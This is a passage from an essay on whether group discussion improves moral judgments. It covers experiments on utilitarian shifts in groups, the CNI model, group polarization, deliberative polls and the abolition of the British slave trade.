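In 1986 Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out conditions under which an answer is demonstrable. Group members who can't solve the problem must know enough to recognize the right solution when someone proposes it. The member who has solved it must have the ability, motivation and time to show the others why the solution is right.

Trouche and colleagues found a case where these conditions partly failed. They asked French ten-year-olds about a collector who buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. He makes €20, but many people say €10, because paying €80 for something he had just sold for €70 seems to wipe out his first gain. Of the 13 groups in which at least one child had the right answer, only 8 settled on it, compared with 14 out of 15 on two other problems. The children who had the right answer could do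 the sum but may not have been able to explain what was wrong with the other answer.

In 1993, Levin and Druyan found that children did worse on a physics problem after discussing it. The problem required them to distinguish ordinary speed from speed of rotation, which most of them had probably never heard of. Given what everyone in the group knew, the children who gave the wrong answer may well have had the better arguments. Moshman himself later wrote that groups can be more or less rational than their members.

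People can't prove an estimate, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, by talking, but averaging many people's guesses often works surprisingly well because their errors partly cancel out. As Mercier and Claidière (2021) point out in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, this relies on diverse and independent opinions, and discussion tends to make opinions less diverse and less independent. That loss matters little on the selection task, because most people make the same mistakes and a vote among a thousand of them would be more reliably wrong than a vote among ten.

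Discussion can still improve estimates. Cosmos' *Crowds within crowds are wiser still* describes an experiment at a 2015 TEDx event in Buenos Aires, where Joaquin Navajas and his colleagues had 5,180 people estimate quantities alone and then in discussion groups. The average of the small groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of a much larger crowd of individuals. Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* describes later work in which groups did better when told to break a quantity into parts and estimate each part. Individuals working alone did not benefit from this method in the same way, so the discussion itself must have added something. But the instruction reduced the groups' errors by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is modest compared with the gains on logic puzzles.

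Confidence also seems to matter more when arguments can't settle the question. Asher Koriat (2012) showed that on perceptual and general-knowledge questions, combining the members' separate answers and giving more weight to the confident ones can reproduce the result of a group discussion.

Moral questions are probably not demonstrable in Laughlin and Ellis's sense. Ruth can recognize at once that her friend is right about her father's loneliness, much as people recognize the proof about Linda. But this corrects only one of her reasons. The friend cannot prove how much his loneliness should count against any wish he has to stay at home. Even some questions with a textbook answer are like this. In 1999, Stanovich and West found that on certain probability problems, arguments for the accepted answer were no more convincing than arguments against it. Trouche and colleagues were not surprised,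 because experts had argued about those problems for years.

Their own experiment in Neuchâtel included a twelfth group with a solver, which they left out of the analysis. Its members understood the logic of the puzzle but answered that you can't tell, reasoning that a widower or someone in a civil union may be neither "married" nor "not married". Leaving them out was reasonable in a study of logic, but in moral arguments people often dispute whether the terms fit the case, for example whether moving a frail man into a care home counts as caring for him or abandoning him.

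## Moral judgments made in groups and alone

Mercier claimed in 2011 that groups can converge on better moral judgments, although nobody can prove the answer to a question like Ruth's. Showing that people answer differently after a discussion isn't enough to test this claim. They may have heard a good reason, but they may also have wanted to agree, felt less responsible for a shared verdict, or felt calmer in company.

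### Children and the answers adults agree on

The clearest evidence of improvement comes from children. Mercier and Sperber's main example in *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics* is Leman and Duveen's study of the broken cups, in which pairs of children who disagreed were five times more likely to end up blaming David, the boy who was trying to get the sweets.

Each pair began with one child on each side, so if the children had only wanted to agree, or if the more stubborn child had always won, about half the pairs should have ended up blaming John. Majority opinion can't explain the result either, since most nine-year-olds blamed John to begin with. However, the children with the mature answer may also have been more forceful.

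Young children often think that pouring water into a taller glass gives you more water. Mercier describes a 1975 study in which second graders who knew better were much more persuasive about such problems than those who didn't. The children who knew better were less persuasive on other questions, so they had not won just by being bossy.

Children also seem to weigh moral arguments before accepting them. In a 1979 experiment that Mercier reviews, they responded much better to hearing how happy poor children would be if they could buy food and toys than to hearing that we should give to people poorer than ourselves. Telling children that they would be happy if they shared their toys worked much less well. Mercier suggests that they know from experience how sharing feels and realize that the claim may not be quite true. Nine-year-olds also respond to arguments about what a wrongdoer intended,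 which is the difference between David and John.

Ann Kruger reported in 1992 that children's moral reasoning gained more from discussion with peers than from discussion with their mothers. Piaget would have expected this, and so would Mercier and Sperber, if children argue with friends but defer to their mothers. Parents' reasons may still help. According to research that Mercier cites, parents who explain their demands tend to have children who are more altruistic, feel more guilt after misbehaving and reason about morality at a higher level. Such parents probably differ from others in many ways, so their explanations may not be the only cause. Children can also state their parents' position correctly and still reject it.

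In 1975, Moshe Blatt and Lawrence Kohlberg reported that pupils who debated moral dilemmas in class moved up Kohlberg's scale of moral reasoning. This is an improvement only if the scale ranks reasons correctly. Pupils might also have moved up by learning more sophisticated phrases from their classmates, without judging anything differently.

### Dilemmas about the greater good

Researchers studying adults have mostly used dilemmas in which someone breaks a moral rule to do more good than harm. In *Moral-Dilemma Judgments*, Gawronski, Ng and Dale describe the trolley problem as the traditional example. Psychologists call accepting the harm for the greater benefit a utilitarian judgment, and siding with the rule a deontological one.

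In *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022) concluded that groups make more utilitarian judgments than individuals. Anita Keshmirian's doctoral thesis, *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (2021), describes the two experiments in full.

In one study, participants judged 16 cases that each ended with somebody breaking a rule for the benefit of many. They rated how acceptable this was, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (totally). Half of the cases came from the standard set of dilemmas about killing some people to save others, and the rest involved things like lying to raise money for people in need. In one case, a German journalist investigating a murder finds evidence that a foreign government ordered it. Publishing the evidence would wreck a trade agreement that will create 10,000 jobs, so the journalist ignores it, and the agreement goes through.

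The first experiment took place in Munich, with 73 people in groups of four or five. Each person first rated all 16 cases alone. Each group then discussed eight of them, for up to three minutes each, and agreed on a rating. Finally, everyone rated all 16 alone again. Groups were more accepting of the rule-breaking than individuals, with about 1.4 times the odds of giving a higher rating. But people's final ratings returned to their starting level, whether or not they had discussed the case.

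The second experiment tested 70 people over video calls, using eight of the original cases. Keshmirian had picked these by the size of their effects in the first experiment, which made the result easier to repeat. The average rating on a seven-point scale was 3.87 alone, 4.11 in the group, and 4.01 alone afterwards. The difference between the first two is reliable but small.

In *"Me" versus "We" in moral dilemmas*, Curseu, Fodor and colleagues (2020) found a similar shift. They had 221 people decide on ten dilemmas, first alone and then in small groups. The groups were more utilitarian than their average member, but less so than their most utilitarian member.

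When groups work on logic puzzles, a single solver usually brings everyone to her answer. Here, the most utilitarian member brought the others only part of the way. This would make sense if she had decent arguments but no proof, though the others may simply have compromised. Curseu and colleagues found that groups became more utilitarian when a minority disagreed about the question itself, and that the majority had no significant influence. This suggests that arguments played some part. But, as Keshmirian points out, nobody asked the participants for their private opinions after the discussion.

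### Why a group might accept more harm

Keshmirian set out rival explanations with different predictions about the group's rating and about what people think once they are alone again. The table adds a row for shared responsibility, which she treats mainly as one way groups make people less anxious.

| What happens in the discussion | The group's rating | Private ratings afterwards |
|---|---|---|
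| Members hear good reasons | More accepting of the harm | Stay more accepting |
| Members feel less stress | More accepting | Go back |
| Members share the responsibility | More accepting | Go back |
| Members want to look principled | Less accepting | Go back |
| Members go along with the majority | Closer to the majority's view | Go back, unless they took the majority's view as evidence |

Keshmirian concludes that reasons did not cause the shift, because the group members' private ratings went back. If they had found each other's reasons convincing, they should have kept their new views. Earlier research had suggested that reasons would matter. In a 1982 study that Keshmirian cites, groups showed more advanced moral reasoning than individuals. Several experiments had also linked reflection to utilitarian judgments, although the best-known of them has replicated poorly.

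This conclusion depends almost entirely on the first experiment. In the second, people kept more than half of the shift when they were alone again (0.14 of 0.24 points), and their final ratings did not differ reliably from either their first ones or the group's, so the change could have been lasting or temporary. Even in the first experiment, people had only 30 seconds per case in the last stage, compared with 90 in the first, so some may have just repeated the answer they remembered giving.

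Keshmirian prefers the explanation that groups reduce stress. Even thinking about breaking a rule is unpleasant, and being in a group may ease the discomfort. This is plausible given other research, in which people accepted more harm after taking lorazepam, an anti-anxiety drug, and less when they were expecting to give a speech in public. In her second experiment, participants filled in an anxiety questionnaire after each stage. As Keshmirian had predicted, they were less anxious after the group stage than after the first private one.

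But participants were even less anxious after the final private stage. If calm makes people accept more harm, their last ratings should have been the most accepting, and they were not. Keshmirian acknowledges this problem and leaves it to further research. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, so people may have grown calmer simply because they were reading about the same grim choices for the second and third time.

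The effect of shared responsibility is harder to isolate. People lie more in groups, and when researchers asked some of them why, they said they had felt less responsible, not that they had wanted to benefit their teammates. Similarly, another part of Keshmirian's thesis shows that observers want less punishment for someone who does harm jointly than for someone who does it alone. But participants in her dilemmas were judging what a fictional character had done, so they shared responsibility for a verdict, which is a much lighter burden than responsibility for a death. The effect might be larger in Ruth's family, who have to decide what to do and live with the result.

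Researchers could test this by having some groups vote on a joint verdict without talking. Members would share the responsibility but hear no reasons, like the silent groups in Lyon who could only show one another their answers.

The wish to look good probably works against a utilitarian shift. *You can't judge me!* (2024) found that people tend to choose the norm-following answer when another person is watching them, but found no such effect for virtual observers. However, some people may prefer to seem clever or decisive, which is how others tend to see utilitarians. Keshmirian asked participants how competent they thought they had seemed and found no connection with their moral ratings. She takes this to rule the explanation out, but her analysis favoured "no connection" by less than two to one, and a study with only 15 groups could easily miss a modest connection.

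The remaining explanation is conformity, the wish to agree. People can change their moral judgments when they learn what others think, even if nobody gives a reason. In one experiment, people who learned that most others opposed the harm became more opposed themselves, but learning that most others accepted it made no difference. Conformity alone therefore doesn't readily explain why groups become more utilitarian. It could still explain why people endorsed group ratings that differed from their private views. In both experiments, the group's rating tended to follow what its members had thought beforehand.

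Suppose Ruth, her brother and an aunt agree over dinner that their father should try the home for a month. The next morning, Ruth may still think it wrong. If so, she has compromised, as families often need to, but her opinion hasn't changed, let alone improved.

### The CNI model

These explanations all treat being "more utilitarian" as a single thing. But someone might approve of killing one person to save five because she cares a lot about the five lives, because she cares little about the rule against killing, or because she is inclined to act. The usual dilemmas cannot distinguish these reasons, since all three lead to the same answer. Psychopaths give more utilitarian answers than other people, and this seems to be because they care less about moral rules, not more about the greater good.

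Bertram Gawronski and his colleagues developed the CNI model to separate the three. It describes a person's answers with three probabilities.

- *C* is the probability that the consequences decide her answer. If they do, she approves of acting when it does more good than harm, and disapproves when it does more harm than good.
- *N* is the probability that a moral norm decides her answer, given that the consequences have not.
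- *I* is the probability that she opts for doing nothing, given that neither the consequences nor a norm has decided the matter. Otherwise she opts for acting.

In an ordinary sacrificial dilemma, the norm forbids the act and the consequences favour it. She will approve if the consequences decide, which has probability *C*. She will also approve if neither the consequences nor the norm decides and she then opts for acting, which has probability (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*). So the chance that she approves is

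*C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*).

The researchers can't work out three unknowns from one such number, so they present each dilemma in four versions. The norm either forbids or requires the act, and the act does either more good than harm or more harm than good. If the act does more harm than good, the first *C* drops out of the formula. If the norm requires the act, the formula gains the term (1 − *C*)*N*, because following the norm now means acting.

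A nurse might, for example, reveal a patient's secret, which a norm forbids, or give a patient his medicine, which a norm requires. The table shows how often a person with *C* = 0.2, *N* = 0.5 and *I* = 0.6 would approve of each act when alone, and how often she would if joining a group changed just one of the three values. The figures are invented.

| What the nurse does | Alone | *C* rises to 0.4 | *N* falls to 0 | *I* falls to 0.2 |
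|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the secret to stop a deadly outbreak | 36% | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Reveals the secret to spare someone a mild cold | 16% | 12% | 32% | 32% |
| Gives a patient the medicine that will cure him | 76% | 82% | 52% | 92% |
| Gives him the last dose, which could have saved several others | 56% | 42% | 32% | 72% |

The first row is the ordinary kind of dilemma, where all three changes raise approval by the same amount. An experiment that used only such dilemmas would therefore show the same "utilitarian shift" whichever change had occurred. The other rows show which change it was.

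Rokosz, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, used the model to compare the two. They found that groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals, but did not differ from them in sensitivity to norms or in general reluctance to act. In terms of the table, groups resemble the column in which *C* rises. (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, report a similar shift in groups of language models, but for different reasons.)

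This counts against the idea that people in groups relax and stop caring about rules, since *N* or *I* should then have fallen. It fits better with an exchange of reasons, in which somebody points out how many people would die, but it doesn't prove that such an exchange took place. A group usually spends longer on a case than a person does alone, and the extra time might by itself lead people to notice the consequences.

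Norms may also matter less in groups than they do to individuals, even if *N* is the same. In the model, norms determine an answer only when consequences have not already done so. In the example, norms determine 40% of the person's answers when she is alone, because (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.4. When *C* rises to 0.4, they determine only 30%.

The middle two rows of the table help show whether the groups' judgments improved, because the right answers there are fairly uncontroversial. No serious moral theory recommends betraying a patient's secret to spare someone a cold, or withholding medicine that would cure a patient and that nobody else needs. A person who becomes more sensitive to consequences does better in both cases, while one who stops caring about norms does worse. So if the groups changed in the way that Rokosz and colleagues describe, their judgments improved in these cases. In the first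 and last rows, a utilitarian would say that their judgments improved too, and a follower of Kant would say that they got worse.

### Groups that become more tolerant

Groups may not become more utilitarian at all. In the conference abstract *Compromising on Moral Issues*, Germar reports two preregistered studies in which people judged ten dilemmas alone, then in groups, then alone again. For each dilemma, they judged how morally acceptable and how morally required both options were. Groups did not shift toward the utilitarian option. They judged both options more acceptable and less strongly required than individuals had.

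Germar describes this as settling on the least common denominator. If Ruth thinks their father must stay at home and her brother thinks their father must move, they may find it easiest to agree that either would be all right.

Keshmirian's participants rated only the act that broke the rule. If her groups had simply become more tolerant, they would have rated that act higher, and she would have recorded a utilitarian shift. They might have been just as tolerant of a journalist who published the evidence even though the country would lose 10,000 jobs, but she did not ask them to rate that choice.

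Germar's explanation fits less well with the results from the CNI model. A group that was more tolerant of everything should also approve more often of acts that do more harm than good, as in the last column of the table, but Rokosz and colleagues found no sign of this. The question format may explain some of the difference, because CNI studies normally ask for a yes or no about a single act, which leaves less room to say that both options are acceptable. A study that used all four versions of each dilemma and had people rate both options would help settle this.

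Germar also found that the discussion changed people's later private judgments, which it didn't do in Keshmirian's first experiment. This change suggests that Germar's participants did more than go along with the group's answer for the sake of agreement. But the groups also tended to move toward the view most members already held, and a majority can change people's minds lastingly without having better arguments.

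### The worst-off person and the confident moderate

Discussion sometimes directs people's attention to the worst-off rather than to the greatest total benefit. In a 2021 study of how people divide resources, Atsushi Ueshima, Hugo Mercier and Tatsuya Kameda concluded that discussion shifted decisions by making people focus on the person who would end up with the least. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues describe the resulting divisions as less equal but beneficial to the worst-off.

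A less equal division can give more to the person who gets the least. For example, three people could receive $5 each, or $6, $9 and $12, or $2, $12 and $20. Someone who cares most about equality will choose the first division, and someone who cares most about the total will choose the third, which adds up to $34. The second is best for whoever gets the least, and on this account discussion favours that kind of choice.

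Keshmirian cites this study as evidence that deliberation can change private opinions for longer than it did in her groups. If so, the wish to agree can't fully explain the change, since that wish should fade once people are alone. People may have heard a consideration they had overlooked and still found it convincing afterward. The argumentative theory also suggests that people may prefer choices they can easily defend, and it's hard to tell someone to her face that she should have $2 so that somebody else can have $20. The philosopher John Rawls would have welcomed the shift whatever its cause, because he thought that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off. A utilitarian would regret the $7 that the group gave up by not choosing the third division.

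These two results may be compatible. In a sacrificial dilemma, the people the act would save are also badly off, since they will otherwise die. Perhaps discussion makes people think harder about whoever stands to lose most, and in these dilemmas there are usually several such people on one side and one on the other. This explanation is speculative, but experimenters could test it with dilemmas in which the larger group faces only a minor loss.

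Many groups fail to agree on moral questions. In 2019, Joaquin Navajas and his colleagues asked groups of three to discuss controversial moral questions and try to agree on an answer. Groups that succeeded often included someone who was confident in a moderate view, along with others who held more extreme views less confidently. The confident moderate had the most influence on the group's answer and seems to have acted as a mediator.

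In a family like Ruth's, an aunt who is sure that both sides have a point may get them to a decision when another hour of argument would not. This explains which groups agree, but not whether they are right. What counts as moderate depends on who is in the room, and the moderate may be badly wrong. Jefferson opposed immediate emancipation but favoured a long-term plan to take young Black people from their parents, educate them and send them to Africa. Among Virginia planters, that may well have sounded like the reasonable middle course.

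## When discussion hardens moral views and when it moderates them

If half a dozen Virginia planters who were mildly against emancipation had spent an evening discussing it, they would probably have gone home more firmly against it. In *The Law of Group Polarization*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1999) argues that deliberation usually has this effect. Group polarization occurs when discussion moves a like-minded group to a more extreme version of its initial view. "More extreme" means further in the direction the group already leaned, so the new view may be better or worse than the old one. But if discussion just pushes people further in that direction, Sunstein sees no systematic reason to expect it to improve their views. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who hopes, as Mercier does, that groups reach better moral judgments.

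Psychologists first noticed the effect in decisions about risk. In 1961 J. A. F. Stoner asked management students questions such as how sound a new company would have to be before someone should leave a secure job for it. The students answered alone, agreed on answers in groups, and then gave their private opinions again. Twelve of the thirteen groups accepted more risk than their typical member had at first. Among the private opinions, 39% moved toward risk, 16% toward caution, and 45% did not change.

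Later experiments found that groups could also become more cautious, for instance about whether to marry. The group's starting point predicted the direction of the shift, and groups that started near an extreme shifted furthest. Moral attitudes shift in the same way. In a 1970 experiment, white people who were inclined to racial prejudice showed more of it after talking to one another, while those who were not inclined to it showed less.

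To look for polarization on live political issues, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, had 63 Colorado citizens discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in groups. Some groups came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and the others from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. After the discussions, the Boulder groups were more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative on all three issues. Members of the same group disagreed less than before, and the gap between the two cities grew significantly.

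The participants' anonymous opinions also became more extreme, so they were not just performing for their neighbours. In Keshmirian's first experiment on dilemmas, by contrast, people's private ratings reverted after the discussion. The study is small, however, and it compares only like-minded groups, so it can't show how a mixed group would have handled the same questions.

### Why like-minded groups move

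Sunstein describes two mechanisms, social comparison and a lopsided pool of arguments.

Social comparison can shift a group's views because people want to look good, to themselves as well as to others. Suppose Ruth thinks of herself as an unusually devoted daughter. At dinner, all five of her friends say they would never put a parent in a home. Her view now looks ordinary, so she says she would give up her job first. If her friends feel the same need to stand out, the whole group's view becomes more extreme. Conformity alone would draw everyone toward the average instead.

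In experiments on risk, people who learned one another's positions without discussing them shifted about half as far as people who talked. This suggests that arguments account for at most part of the shift. The rest may come from vanity, from treating what others think as evidence, or both.

The other mechanism would work even on people who didn't care how they looked. Suppose six people favour a ban on keeping hens in cages. Each knows three arguments for the ban and one against it. They don't all know the same ones, and together they know nine for and three against. Once everyone has spoken, the ratio is still three to one, but each person's margin has grown from two arguments to six.

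If the arguments are like independent pieces of evidence, everyone in the group is right to become surer, and so more extreme, after the discussion. Nine heads and three tails are much stronger evidence that a coin favours heads than three heads and one tail, although the ratio is the same. Suppose that each person starts out undecided, that every argument for the ban doubles the odds that it is right, and that every argument against it halves them. Someone who knows three arguments for and one against should put the odds at 4 to 1 (2³ ÷ 2¹), a probability of 80%. After the discussion, when she knows nine for and three against, she should put them at 64 to 1 (2⁹ ÷ 2³), or about 98%.

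The same six people can easily become surer than they should be. The table shows how, with the same doubling and halving.

| What happens in the discussion | Arguments a member counts | How sure she becomes | Arguments there really are | How sure she should be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members share everything, and all the arguments are distinct | 9 for, 3 against | 98% | 9 for, 3 against | 98% |
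| She counts an argument again each time somebody repeats it | 18 for, 6 against | Over 99.9% | 9 for, 3 against | 98% |
| Nobody mentions the arguments against | 9 for, and the 1 against that she knew | 99.6% | 9 for, 3 against | 98% |
| The nine arguments for are three arguments in different words | 9 for, 3 against | 98% | 3 for, 3 against | 50% |
| Opponents outside the room know another 3 for and 9 against | 9 for, 3 against | 98% | 12 for, 12 against | 50% |

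In the case in the last row, she can't weigh arguments she hasn't heard, but she can notice that everyone at the meeting already favoured the ban and allow for what other people might have said. The fourth row describes what is probably the most common problem with moral arguments, which is that they are seldom independent. For example, "cages are cruel" and "hens suffer in cages" sound like separate arguments but make almost the same point.

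Glaeser and Sunstein (2007), in *Extremism and Social Learning*, work out a more general version. People estimate some unknown quantity, starting from a shared guess of zero. Each then receives a private signal, a piece of information that is accurate on average but imprecise. If the starting guess deserves as much weight as *w* signals, the best estimate for a group of *n* people who pool independent signals is

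(sum of the signals) ÷ (*w* + *n*).

If *w* is 4 and three people receive the signals 0, 1 and 2, each person alone should divide her signal by 5, which gives estimates of 0, 0.2 and 0.4. Together they should divide 3 by 7, which gives about 0.43. The group's estimate is more extreme than any member's, though nobody has made a mistake. Something similar happened in a 1989 experiment. People estimated the leading causes of death in the United States, first alone and then in groups of three. The groups were more accurate, and many of their better answers fell outside the range of their members' first guesses.

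Now suppose that all three people received the signal 1 because they had read the same newspaper. They have one piece of information between them, so they should stay at 0.2. If they treat it as three pieces, they will move to 0.43. Six people making the same mistake would move to 0.6, so a bigger group can make a bigger error. Glaeser and Sunstein call such people Credulous Bayesians. They update their beliefs correctly but forget that their friends' opinions may come from the same source, a biased selection of people, or a wish for approval.

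Glaeser and Sunstein think this fits the Colorado groups better than perfect reasoning does. The participants had been exposed to much the same influences for years, and few could add anything new on climate science, or on affirmative action and civil unions, which the whole country had argued about at length. That depends partly on what counts as new. A man in Colorado Springs who hears for the first time what happened when his neighbour's partner was in hospital learns something relevant to civil unions, but he could have guessed from living there that five neighbours share his opinion. In any case, the two cities moved apart on the same questions, so it is unlikely that views were improving in both.

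### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin has spent decades organizing deliberative polls. Researchers survey a sample of the public, give the participants material setting out the competing arguments, have them discuss the issues in small moderated groups, and survey them again. Sunstein acknowledges that Fishkin's groups don't systematically polarize.

One of these polls was held in Omagh, Northern Ireland, where a bomb planted by a splinter group of the Irish Republican Army had killed 29 people and injured more than 200 in 1998. Fishkin, Robert Luskin and two colleagues asked a sample of Catholics and Protestants to discuss education policy. According to *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics*, even discussing religiously mixed schools didn't push the two groups further apart. Participants changed their minds on several points, knew much more about the policy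 afterwards, and found one another more trustworthy and more open to reason than they had expected. Mixed schooling was a contentious subject in Omagh, though less so than the bombing would have been.

The best data come from America in One Room, in which 523 registered voters from 47 states spent a long weekend discussing immigration, health care, the economy and taxes, the environment, and foreign policy. They rated 49 policy proposals before and after. Stanford News (2021) reports that Democrats and Republicans were extremely polarized on 26 of these proposals and moved closer on 22 of the 26, with statistically significant movement on 19. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants' dislike of the other party also fell substantially.

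Some of the proposals picked as the most divisive will have looked especially divisive by chance, and the gap on those would shrink if the researchers simply asked again. To guard against this, they put the same questions to a control group of 844 people who did not take part in the weekend.

The change in attitudes may not have lasted. PolicyEd (2022), an educational website, says that participants moderated their views in the short run and were more likely to engage in civil society in the long run, but one of its discussion questions is worded as if they eventually returned to their old views. If they did, the weekend had a less lasting effect on their opinions than the Fishkin and Siu results might suggest. That wouldn't prove the arguments were poor, because the participants went home to people who mostly shared their old views and had not attended.

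### What the moderator, the briefing and the mix contribute

Colorado and America in One Room differed in several ways at once, so it isn't obvious which difference mattered. Sunstein mainly credits the briefing material. In the usual polarization experiments, the only arguments are the ones participants bring. A balanced briefing adds arguments that nobody in a like-minded group would have supplied. If someone had given the six opponents of cages a sheet with six more good arguments against the ban, they would have had nine arguments on each side.

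Reading alone doesn't seem to be enough, however. In *Reasoning Is for Arguing*, Mercier and the political theorist Hélène Landemore cite studies in which control groups that received the same information but didn't discuss it changed their attitudes much less than the groups that did, or not at all. They add that people may read more carefully when they expect to discuss the material, so the effect of the briefing may depend partly on expecting a discussion.

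Participants in a discussion swap facts as well as arguments, and Mercier and Landemore admit that the available evidence can't separate their effects. They think argument plays an important part, because people who disagree rarely take each other's word for things. Larry Diamond, an organizer of America in One Room, stressed personal contact instead. He told Stanford News that people "began to see one another as human beings", and attitudes shifted as participants learned how a proposal would affect somebody they had met. An immigrant's account of her own life gives her listeners a reason to change their minds, but it also makes them feel something, and Haidt would attribute the shift to the feeling.

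The evidence that mixed groups moderate views is more direct. Several laboratory experiments, the earliest from 1966, found that groups whose members disagree at the start tend to depolarize. Kasper Hansen studied people who received new information about a political issue and then discussed it with family and friends. They learned mostly facts that supported what they already thought. At a deliberative weekend that followed, the same participants talked with people who held other opinions and learned more of the facts on the opposing side.

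Sunstein notes that we can't decide which range of views a group needs without first making some judgment about the question it is discussing. For example, few people today would want a discussion of slavery to include its defenders in proportion to their numbers in 1780, and even fewer would accept a discussion that excluded slaves.

The moderator's effect is the hardest of the three to assess. A good moderator can draw out a shy member's objection and stop anyone from wearing the others down by repetition, the way Ruth's friend did. Friendliness may matter too, since Sunstein reports that people are less likely to move toward a view when unfriendly members push it. But a deliberative poll supplies the moderator, the briefing and the mix together. Experimenters could separate their effects by giving a like-minded group from Colorado Springs a balanced briefing and a moderator, and giving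 a mixed group neither.

### Conditions for good deliberation

Mercier and Landemore think the argumentative theory explains why discussion hardens views in some groups and moderates them in others. They define deliberation as an exchange in which people who disagree assess and answer each other's arguments, so that each person's myside bias checks the other's. In a like-minded group, nobody has much reason to look for flaws in the others' arguments, and since members hold the same view for partly different reasons, each of them picks up new support for it. The same happens when dissenters are present but keep quiet.

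A person alone can partly reproduce these conditions by seriously trying to argue the other side. For groups, Mercier and Landemore suggest voting before the discussion. If everyone already agrees, the group could appoint a devil's advocate or skip the discussion.

One objection is that this account can be made to fit any result. Its defenders can say that a group whose views improve has deliberated and that a like-minded group that polarizes has not. If a mixed group polarizes, perhaps its members weren't listening, since Mercier and Landemore say that someone who uses an argument only to come up with counterarguments isn't truly taking part. A member who never changes their mind may, like Teiki, be sensibly deferring to experts. Mercier and Landemore also say that their theory makes predictions only about reasoning, not about politeness or the other things that affect a discussion, which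 makes it tempting to credit reasoning with the successes and blame something else for the failures.

The objection is fair when applied to listening, because observers often judge whether people listened by whether they changed their views. It is much weaker when applied to who is in the group, because a researcher can find out what people think before they meet and so predict which groups will polarize. It would be strong evidence against the theory if discussion regularly left members further apart in groups with a real division of opinion, a shared interest in the answer and freedom to speak.

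So far they mostly haven't, but this success favours the theory over its rivals less than it might seem. Group members would also converge on a middle position if they were conformists, or if they were tired and wanted to leave. Even the lopsided pool of arguments explains both polarization and its absence without any claim about why reasoning evolved.

In a better test, experimenters would give the minority in each mixed group either a strong or a weak argument to put forward. The theory predicts that the majority will move further toward the minority when the argument is strong. Explanations based on conformity or compromise predict no difference. The theory's prediction could well fail for moral questions, since strong arguments about Julie and Mark did almost no better than weak ones when people read them alone. The experimenters would also need an independent measure of an argument's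 strength.

### The abolition of the British slave trade

Mercier and Sperber's largest example of moral argument in practice is the abolition of the British slave trade in 1807. At the end of the eighteenth century, Britain dominated the Atlantic trade and had just acquired vast territories in the Americas, where slave labor was expected to produce great wealth. Defenders of the trade claimed that life in Africa was barely endurable and that slaves enjoyed music and tobacco on the voyage. They also warned that abolition would leave widows and orphans all over Britain. Few people in Britain knew enough to contradict them.

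Thomas Clarkson spent years collecting evidence around England. It went into an *Abstract* that became the abolition movement's main weapon. Former slavers testified to what they had seen, and freed slaves published their life stories. In Parliament, William Wilberforce argued from his opponents' own premises. Their favourite authority, Edward Long's *History of Jamaica*, said that the slaves who did the least and easiest work had the most children. Wilberforce replied that if owners were less brutal, the slave population would sustain itself and nobody would need the slave trade. In 1792 three-quarters of the House of Commons voted to abolish the trade gradually.

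According to the argumentative theory, this is how persuasion should work. Mercier and Sperber allow that other factors helped, "from economy to international politics", but they don't say how much.

In Mercier and Sperber's account, the slave trade still had a profitable future when Britain abolished it, and its defenders' strongest arguments were about money. This is evidence against a purely economic explanation, in which Britain gave up the trade because it was no longer profitable. But economic interest still seems to have affected who listened to the abolitionists, since it is easier to accept an argument when somebody else will bear the cost. The House of Lords, which was closer to the slavers, asked for more time when the Commons had already voted.

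Religion may explain why the argument against slavery succeeded when it did. Christianity had sanctioned slavery for centuries, so appealing to people's Christianity was not much of an argument against it until the Quakers and others began to read the Bible differently. Wilberforce seems to have become receptive only after converting to evangelical Christianity. Mercier and Sperber can accommodate this, because an argument needs premises the listener already believes. They still have to explain how people came to believe the premises, and a religious conversion is not obviously a response to argument.

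Appiah, who pointed out that the arguments against slavery were old, thinks that honour made the difference. Abolitionists constantly appealed to national pride. The historian Seymour Drescher holds that the main force behind popular abolitionism was the contradiction between Britain's image of itself as the freest and most religious of nations and its leading part in the slave trade. Pointing out a contradiction is an argument, and Mercier and Sperber treat it as the abolitionists' essential tool. But people might give up a practice because it embarrasses their nation, without concluding that it was wrong. We can't tell from petitions and votes whether people were embarrassed or had changed their moral views.

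The timing is also hard to explain mainly by argument. The Commons had heard the case by 1792, but the slave trade continued for another fifteen years because the French Revolution and then Napoleon made all radical movements suspect. The arguments could not succeed until political conditions improved, though they must have been persuasive enough to keep their supporters until then.

Group polarization may even have helped. The early abolitionists were a like-minded minority, and Quakers who met to discuss slavery probably left more hostile to it. Liverpool merchants probably became more hostile to abolition in the same way. But both sides then had to argue in public, where Clarkson's evidence could contradict the story about music and tobacco.

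## What a person can achieve by moral reflection alone

Clarkson seems to have become an abolitionist largely by himself. In 1785 he won a Latin essay competition at Cambridge on whether it is lawful to enslave people against their will. On the ride to London he got off his horse and sat down by the road, thinking that if what he had written was true, somebody ought to end slavery. Nobody was arguing with him at the time, though he had taken much of his material from a book by the Quaker Anthony Benezet.

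His story is hard to reconcile with the view that people reasoning alone only find excuses for what they already do. Philosophers have also proposed methods that should make solitary reflection more reliable.

### Two methods for thinking alone

Immanuel Kant's moral test starts from a maxim, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* describes as roughly the intention on which a person acts. Kant imagines a man who plans to borrow money by promising to repay it, though he knows he can't. The man should state his maxim, including his circumstances and purpose, then picture a world in which everyone in his position does the same. His plan would fail there because nobody would believe such promises, so he must not act on it. Other maxims pass this step but fail the next, in which the person considers whether he could want to live in such a world. A man who never helps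 anybody can picture everyone behaving like him, but he can't reasonably want it, since he will sometimes need help.

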